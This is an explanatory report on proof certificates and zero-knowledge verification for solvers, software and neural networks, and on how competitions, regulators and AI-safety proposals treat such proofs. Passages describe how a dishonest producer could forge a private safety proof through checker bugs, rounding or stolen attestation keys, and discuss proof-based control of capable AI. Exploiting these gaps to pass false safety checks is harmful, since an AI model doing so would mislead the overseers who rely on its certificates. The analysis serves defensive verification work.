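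ZKUNSAT turns the clauses into polynomials. It assigns each variable and its negation two numbers that add up to 1. For instance, *x* could be 2 and "not *x*" −1, and *y* could be 3 and "not *y*" −2. The polynomial for a clause is zero at exactly the numbers assigned to the variables and negated variables in the clause, so "*x* or *y*" becomes (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) and "*x* or not *y*" becomes (*t* − 2)(*t* + 2). The empty clause becomes 1.

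To justify the step to "*x*", the producer must show two things:

- The polynomial for the first clause, multiplied by some polynomial, equals (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3).
- The polynomial for the second clause, multiplied by some polynomial, equals (*t* − 2)(*t* + 2).

The first equation means the first clause contains nothing except *x* and *y*, and the second means the second clause contains nothing except *x* and "not *y*". So *x* has to be true whether *y* is true or false. Both multipliers are 1 here, but a clause with fewer alternatives would need a longer multiplier.

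Suppose a producer claims that "*x*" follows from the first and third clauses. The third, "not *x* or *z*", becomes (*t* + 1)(*t* − 4). Every multiple of this polynomial is 0 at *t* = 4, but (*t* − 2)(*t* + 2) is 12 there, so no multiplier works. Choosing a variable other than *y* doesn't help.

The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. The producer commits to the polynomials for all the clauses in the proof, padded to the same length.
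2. For each step, the producer commits to the two clauses it uses, the variable it removes and the two multipliers. A further procedure confirms that both clauses come from earlier in the proof, without revealing which ones they are.
3. The recipient picks a random value of *t*, and the two sides use the tags to check the equations at that value. Two different polynomials of degree 300 agree at no more than 300 of the 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a false equation almost certainly fails.
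4. The two sides confirm that the last polynomial is 1.

According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, the recipient learns only that a proof exists, how many steps it has and how large its largest clause is.

The result is not a portable certificate, however. A recipient who knows the 7 and the 5 can compute a correct tag for any number, and could therefore fake a record of a successful check. Anyone who did not take part has no reason to trust the record, so the producer has to repeat the protocol for every new recipient.

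### How large a hidden proof can be

Luo and colleagues tested ZKUNSAT on Linux and Windows device drivers. They translated each driver into a formula that covered runs with up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, between 6 and 26. Each check took less than five minutes.

A larger proof, with 64,000 steps and up to 2,887 alternatives in a clause, took about three hours, and one with 600,000 steps ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. By comparison, cake_lpr checked an ordinary proof with 9.5 million steps in 44 seconds. A proof of the size needed for the Pythagorean triples problem is far too large to check while keeping it hidden.

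If the program is secret, the producer can hide the formula too. But the recipient then needs a proof that the hidden formula describes the secret program, because the producer could otherwise commit to a formula about a different, harmless program. Luo and colleagues leave this problem open. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends private checking to SMT formulas and hides both the formula and its proof, as a building block for proofs about proprietary programs.

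Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh's zkPi (2024) produces a short file that lets anyone check that a Lean theorem has a proof without seeing the proof. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, in at most four and a half minutes each. *microlean macrolean*, a student report from MIT, notes that zkPi leaves out several features of Lean, including quotient types, which the standard axiom `Quot.sound` is about.

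### Private proofs about neural networks

Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, lets a producer prove to a recipient that a network is robust near a given input without revealing its weights. They first agree on the input, the distance around it, the claim to be proved and the network's architecture. The producer then runs CROWN, a fast verifier that encloses each activation function between straight lines. The producer commits to the weights and all of CROWN's intermediate results, and proves that each result follows from the earlier ones.

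The recipient also needs to know that the lines enclose the activation function. For ReLU, it is enough to check that the upper line meets the function's graph at both ends of the interval, because the graph never rises above a line between two of its points. S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid require checks at up to four points.

For S-shaped functions, the usual checks depend on where these points lie relative to the interval, and the interval depends on the secret weights. Revealing which checks apply would therefore leak information about the weights. Zhong and colleagues replaced these checks with a single set of conditions that works in every case.

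The largest ReLU network tested recognises handwritten digits and has 2.9 million parameters. Its proof took 226 seconds to produce and just under 10 seconds to check, and filled 17 megabytes. Running CROWN without producing a proof took 0.44 seconds, so a recipient with access to the weights could redo the verification about 20 times faster than check the private proof.

Several limitations matter to a recipient:

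- Each proof covers the surroundings of one input. Covering a large region could take thousands of proofs. At 37 seconds each, the time for a much smaller network that controls a simulated lunar lander, 13,000 of them would take about five and a half days on one processor core.
- The timings come from versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect the private versions to increase the producer's time by a small constant factor, but they have not measured it.
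- PANDA rounds the weights and CROWN's calculations to whole numbers, and nobody has proved that the rounded bounds guarantee robustness. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN did. But Murray's altered networks show that a dishonest producer can choose weights for which rounding matters. According to Zhong and colleagues, a rival system called Azkaban does account for the rounding, but it is slower and its proofs are larger.
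- The architecture is public. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, describe a way to hide it too, and say that their protocol scales to a billion parameters.

Other systems have different trade-offs. FairProof proves that a network treats similar people similarly, but only for networks with about 100 parameters. It issues a separate certificate to each client, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that FairProof therefore gives no guarantee before deployment. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Its method uses the parameters and summary information about the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues consider its bounds weaker.

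Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, let the model's owner and the recipient run CROWN jointly, so that the recipient can keep the input secret as well. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds. But Zhong and colleagues note that the method assumes the model's owner follows the protocol, so it is unsuitable for a recipient who suspects the owner of cheating.

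### One output or every input?

Most zero-knowledge research on neural networks instead aims to prove that a network produced a particular output. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* considers customers who pay for answers from one model and worry that the provider is using a cheaper or faulty one. The provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) reports that such proofs require a lot of computation and lose precision because they represent real numbers with a fixed number of digits.

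Like a test, a proof of this kind covers only one input, and it does not show that the output is safe. For the small network *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), it could show that *f*(0.9) = 0.9.

The two kinds of proof work well together. If a producer proves that a committed network has a safety property, and then proves that each answer came from that same network, the recipient knows that the answers come from a network with that property.

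### Sending an auditor or using secure hardware

The recipient can send an auditor to the developer's premises instead of using cryptography. The auditor runs an ordinary checker on the real weights and reports only the result. This is fast and works for any certificate format. The auditor can also run several checkers, read the surrounding software and question the engineers. But the developer may have tampered with a computer it supplies, and a computer the auditor brings could be used to take the weights out of the building. To reduce both risks, the two sides could use a machine that both have inspected and that never leaves the premises.

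The other option is to run the checker in secure hardware, which keeps its memory secret even from the machine's operator and can attest to which software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for safety benchmarks. The developer and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data into the hardware, which runs the audit and signs the result. They publish the result in a public registry. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on the language model Llama 3.1. The same setup could run a proof checker instead of a benchmark, without most of the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

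| Method | What the recipient must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the programs that implement it | The same |
| Auditor on the premises | The auditor's honesty and skill, and the computer | The auditor's discretion |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer, and the hardware's resistance to tampering | The same, and that the checker's output does not leak the weights |

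All three also depend on the checker itself. A developer that runs a secure-hardware audit on its own premises has unlimited time to attack the machine, and if it stole the signing key, it could attest to a check that never took place. The Foreshadow attack extracted such keys from Intel processors in 2018. Putting the machine in a building that neither side controls would be safer.

### What secrecy costs the recipient

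A zero-knowledge proof adds cryptographic assumptions to the trusted computing base. PANDA's commitments, for example, rely on a problem about elliptic curves being hard to solve. A producer with a large quantum computer could solve it and forge proofs.

Programming errors are a more immediate danger. In June 2025, zkSecurity (2025) found a soundness bug in a zero-knowledge program on the Solana blockchain that could have let attackers manipulate confidential transfers. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a review of a zero-knowledge library, lists 13 issues, including two of high severity. *ArkLib*, a Lean library of machine-checked proofs about zero-knowledge protocols, can reduce the risk of design mistakes, but a program can still implement a correct design wrongly.

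The producer proves the result of running a public program, and that program can also have bugs. In March 2026, Google researchers published zero-knowledge proofs that they had efficient quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the circuits. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how bugs in the program that measured the circuits made it possible to forge a proof with better figures than Google's. If the circuit had been public, anyone could have counted its operations and noticed the forgery.

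A false safety proof would be similarly hard to notice. Experts traced the Collatz disproof to a kernel bug because they could inspect the file. If Ramana Kumar had published only a zero-knowledge proof that Lean's kernel accepted a disproof, they would have had no file to inspect. The recipient of a hidden certificate also can't run a second checker on it, or recheck it after someone repairs the first. They have to ask the producer for a new proof each time, and a producer who exploited the bug has a strong reason to refuse.

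The recipient can review only the public part of the statement. If the producer of the earlier claim about a self-steering vehicle had kept the claim's contradictory assumption secret, a zero-knowledge proof of the claim would still have passed, and no reader could have found the contradiction. A recipient should therefore insist on seeing the specification, the assumptions and the world model, and let the producer hide only the weights, the code and the proof.

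This division suits a network with a narrow task, because the input region and the forbidden outputs reveal little about the weights. It is harder to apply to ordinary software, whose specifications often refer to the program's internal data. The developer would have to restate the property in terms of the program's external behavior, then prove in private that the internal conditions guarantee it.

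## Who demands proof certificates today?

Organisers of research competitions have the strictest requirements for proof certificates. They run other people's solvers on hundreds or thousands of problems and often don't know the answers. Safety regulators accept and occasionally require formal proofs, but they mostly ask about the tool and process behind them. The main laws and company policies on advanced AI call for tests and documents.

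### SAT solvers: no proof, no points

The SAT Competition has required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013. By 2020, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, the rule covered every entrant in the Main track. A solver that reports "no solution" must now write its proof to a file, and the entrant chooses in advance which checker will read it. The choices for 2026, listed in the SAT Competition's *Output Format*, include cake_lpr, whose correctness proof extends down to machine code.

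Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or incorrect proof disqualifies a solver from every award. A correct answer earns nothing if the checker runs out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives that year's limits as 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 for the checking.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the checkers found no wrong proofs and the organisers found no faulty solvers, though 44 checks ran out of time. We can't infer from this how many wrong answers the rule prevented, because entrants who expect a check can run the same checker beforehand and repair their solvers. Most of the benefit presumably comes from those early repairs.

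One track of the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition, which covers a related kind of problem, has no such rule. The organisers can check a proposed solution, but they can check an answer of "no solution" only by seeing whether another solver found a solution. The results page, PB competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), warns that such an answer "is not reliable".

Checking proofs places a burden on the organisers. When the SAT Competition moved to a new computer cluster in 2025, the memory available to each run fell from 128 to 30 gigabytes, and some checks of large proofs crashed. The Parallel track still doesn't require proofs. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that a parallel solver that checked its proof while running did much worse in 2026 than the same team's unchecked version. But the two versions were built on different solvers, so we can't tell how much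 of the gap came from checking. In 2024, a parallel solver with this kind of checking came third, solving 345 formulas to the winner's 353.

### Software verifiers: witnesses

SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, requires weaker evidence than a proof certificate. A verifier that finds a bug must supply a violation witness, which guides another tool towards the bug. A verifier that reports a program correct must, in many categories, supply a correctness witness, which is usually a set of invariants. A validator then tries to prove the program correct, using these invariants as hints. It may have to search, so a correctness witness is generally not a proof certificate in the strict sense.

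*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) sets out the competition's rules for 2026. A correct verdict of "holds" earns 2 points if a validator confirms the witness, and a wrong one loses 32. Where no witness is needed, guessing "holds" raises the expected score only if the guess is wrong less than once in 17 times. The organisers also cut the time for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to push developers towards witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

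The witness rule mainly affects correct answers. In the category about unreachable code, the verifier ESBMC-kind made no mistakes. It earned points on 7,273 tasks but got none for another 2,456, a quarter of its correct answers, because they lacked a confirmed witness.

It is harder to say whether the rule also reduces wrong answers. The medallists in the six main C categories wrongly reported 28 programs as correct, all in memory safety and concurrency, where a correct "holds" needed no confirmed witness. I think this is only a hint that requiring witnesses reduces errors, because one new verifier produced 22 of the 28 and programs with several threads are difficult anyway. The medallists in the termination category also made no such mistakes, even though witnesses didn't count there either.

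The validators are large programs that make mistakes too. The validator based on UAutomizer, which also won the overall ranking as a verifier, confirmed 11 bad correctness witnesses among about 74,000 that it decided. Even this count is uncertain, because nobody knows the right verdict for many witnesses. In those cases the organisers accept a verdict if at least two validators reach a result and 75% of them agree, so a mistake that most validators share would count as the right answer.

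### Hardware model checkers

A model checker for hardware decides whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state. In 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition made certificates compulsory in its track for safety properties of circuits described bit by bit.

The certificate is itself a circuit. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025) explains that it must have an inductive property, like the invariant for Euclid's algorithm, and must simulate the original circuit. The tool Certifaiger translates both requirements into SAT problems. A recipient who doesn't trust the SAT solver could have it produce proofs and check those with a verified checker. Certifaiger's translation would then be the main thing left to trust.

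The number of entrants to the Hardware Model Checking Competition rose from three to nine when it introduced certificates, even though these meant more work for developers. Eight model checkers produced certificates, and some entrants told the organisers that writing a correct model checker had been far more work than adding them. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, 2025) reports that the certificates were compact and took little computation to check, and that the winner outperformed the best earlier model checker that issued none. That improvement could have come from a better search method, but the certificates clearly didn't prevent it.

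The rule does not apply to every track. According to HWMCC (2025), entrants in the tracks for circuits described at a higher level had to prove only the bugs they found. In the track with certificates, each solver had one hour to run, and validation could take up to ten hours. An answer counted only if validation succeeded.

| Competition | What an answer of "no counterexample" needs | What examines it |
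|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2026, Main track | A proof | A verified checker |
| Hardware model checking 2025, bit-level safety | A certificate | Certifaiger and a SAT solver |
| SV-COMP 2026 | A correctness witness, in some categories | Another verification tool |
| Pseudo-Boolean competition 2026, WBO track | Nothing | Comparison with other solvers |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | Nothing | Comparison with other verifiers |

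VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, is the closest to AI safety and is in the bottom row. Marabou and PICID can already produce proofs, so a small track with compulsory certificates seems feasible. Hardware model checking started with such a track.

### How regulators treat a verification tool

Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a manufacturer has to qualify any tool that automates or replaces a required activity if nobody verifies the tool's output in the way the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means showing that it can be trusted for that purpose. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five levels of qualification. A code generator can put a new error into the aircraft, so for the most critical software it needs the strictest level, TQL-1. A verifier can only overlook an error, so it needs the mildest level, TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the manufacturer uses its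 results to justify skipping other work on critical software.

Another companion, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. Those that do must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the claim that the method is sound, and list and defend their assumptions. DO-333 doesn't require anyone to use formal methods or to supply a proof as a separate file.

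A certificate can still save a manufacturer a lot of work. In 2017, Lucas Wagner, Alain Mebsout and colleagues tried two ways to get Kind 2, a model checker for control software, approved. They prepared the documents needed to qualify Kind 2 itself, a large tool that depends on external solvers. They also had Kind 2 produce proof certificates and planned to qualify only the program that checks them. With the second approach, the manufacturer doesn't have to show anything about how Kind 2 searches, and can install a new version without repeating the qualification.

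The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, makes the saving explicit. Take a verifier that is supposed to show that a brake controller never ignores the pedal:

1. Could a fault in the verifier let a dangerous error through? It could, so the verifier has tool impact TI2.
2. Would anyone notice such a fault? If nothing downstream is likely to catch it, the detection rating is TD3, the worst.
3. Together these give the highest tool confidence level, TCL3, and the manufacturer has to qualify the verifier, for example by validating it extensively.

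Now suppose the verifier issues a certificate for every "safe" verdict and an independent checker examines each one. The manufacturer can argue that the checker would almost certainly catch a false verdict, which is rating TD1. That gives TCL1, for which the standard requires no qualification of the verifier. The checker needs its own assessment, but it is much smaller. An assessor could also reasonably ask whether the certificate covers the real controller or, as with Marabou's proofs, a simplified version of it.

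The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, requires formal evidence at the top two of its seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the security policy. Level 7 also requires formal descriptions of what the product does and of its high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. The proof does not cover the code, which evaluators check by testing and review. A licensed laboratory examines the evidence, so a customer normally gets the laboratory's verdict and no file to check. Vendors choose which level to aim for, and very few choose the seventh.

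### What AI developers have to provide

The main AI laws don't require proof certificates or any other formal proof. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires technical documentation and test results for high-risk systems, and evaluations, including adversarial testing, for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

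The companies' own policies are similar. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025 base precautions on tests of what a model can do. At some thresholds, Google DeepMind's also calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A formal proof could be part of that evidence, but the definition doesn't require one.

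Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety case with quantified guarantees, so that society can set a limit on, for example, the number of serious accidents per year. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade, and they attribute the improvement to a deeper theory of engineering. The comparison supports having a theory, but it supports proofs less strongly, because bridge builders also improved their materials and still rely on safety margins and inspections for what the theory leaves out.

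Dalrymple's employer, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is funding an attempt to build what the proposal needs. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The original plan had three parts: a shared language and tools for world models, specifications and certificates; AI systems that would use these tools to produce verified controllers; and trials in areas such as energy networks. ARIA funds research and cannot require AI developers to submit certificates, but if the programme succeeds, it could give regulators something specific to ask for.

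### Could anyone comply?

Requiring proofs about advanced AI would amount to banning it if nobody could produce them. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that such proofs are feasible and that nothing else will keep very capable AI under control. In their plan, a neural network learns to do a task. AI tools then extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, and other AI tools prove that the code meets a specification. Hardware runs only code that has a valid proof. People would then only have to trust the checker and understand the specification, however clever the AI is.

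In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that proofs are about symbols, while the AI threats people most fear would happen in the physical world. Nobody has a model of human biology good enough to prove what a new molecule will do to a patient, he argued, and even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use it. Dickson doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon. He also thought that guarantees about physical systems would not be portable, because a recipient would have to keep inspecting the real machine to know that the proof still applied.

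Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of accurate. Suppose that a factory robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second. If people never move faster than 2 metres per second, they cover at most 1 metre in that time and the robot at most half a metre. A robot that starts to brake whenever somebody is within 1.5 metres will have stopped before they meet. The proof needs one generous limit on walking speed and no theory of what people want. (It also needs a sensor that sees the person in time.)

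This works because the danger depends on distance, and physics limits how quickly distance can change. I can't think of a similar limit on what a persuasive message might lead a reader to do. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would include disastrous ones, so the only system provably safe under it would be one that never sends a message. Critics made a similar objection soon after the proposal appeared. They asked for a specification that lets an AI system change somebody's mind for good reasons but not drive them mad, and they predicted that cautious specifications would produce systems that do nothing. Supporters respond by narrowing the task, for instance to robots that install solar panels and talk to people only through a fixed script. That would be valuable, but it means giving up on proving that a general chatbot is safe.

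More recent critics criticize other parts of the plan. Kang and Kim's "schema" condition is a more precise version of Dickson's first point, since no derivation can show that a model's symbols match the deployed system. DeMillo and Lipton doubt the checkers.

### What the proof-writing results change

AI systems now write long proofs about real software, though when Dickson wrote it was still reasonable to doubt that they soon would. Lean's developers describe a project by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that use memory in unsafe ways. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. One expert estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, which would make the speed-up four or five times. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine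 cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

Microsoft engineers are rewriting the company's main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying the code in Lean as it changes. One of them, Son Ho, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The Lean developers, however, report that tools which turn a program into statements to prove have scaled badly in proof assistants. They have built a new framework because verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal would otherwise be too slow. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is a partner in a current project to verify Signal's protocol and its implementation.

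These results confirm one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, that AI would make proofs easy to produce. They give much less support to the step before it, in which someone must turn a large neural network into readable code without losing its abilities. Sergey and Microsoft started with code that people could already read, and skill at writing proofs doesn't provide a way to do that conversion. The networks with checked certificates are still tiny compared with a language model.

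Dickson's forecast about AI looks too pessimistic for software, but his main objection still holds, because a better prover doesn't measure a patient's cells or inspect a data centre. AI could help scientists build better world models, but that is a different skill from proving, and people would have to test those world models against reality. The same progress makes DeMillo and Lipton's worry more serious, because AI models that write proofs well also found several of the flaws in Lean's kernel.

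If proofs are easy to produce, the effort in the guaranteed safe AI proposal shifts to the specification and the world model. A regulator could also realistically set a more modest requirement, asking for proofs about the ordinary software that surrounds a model, like Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow.
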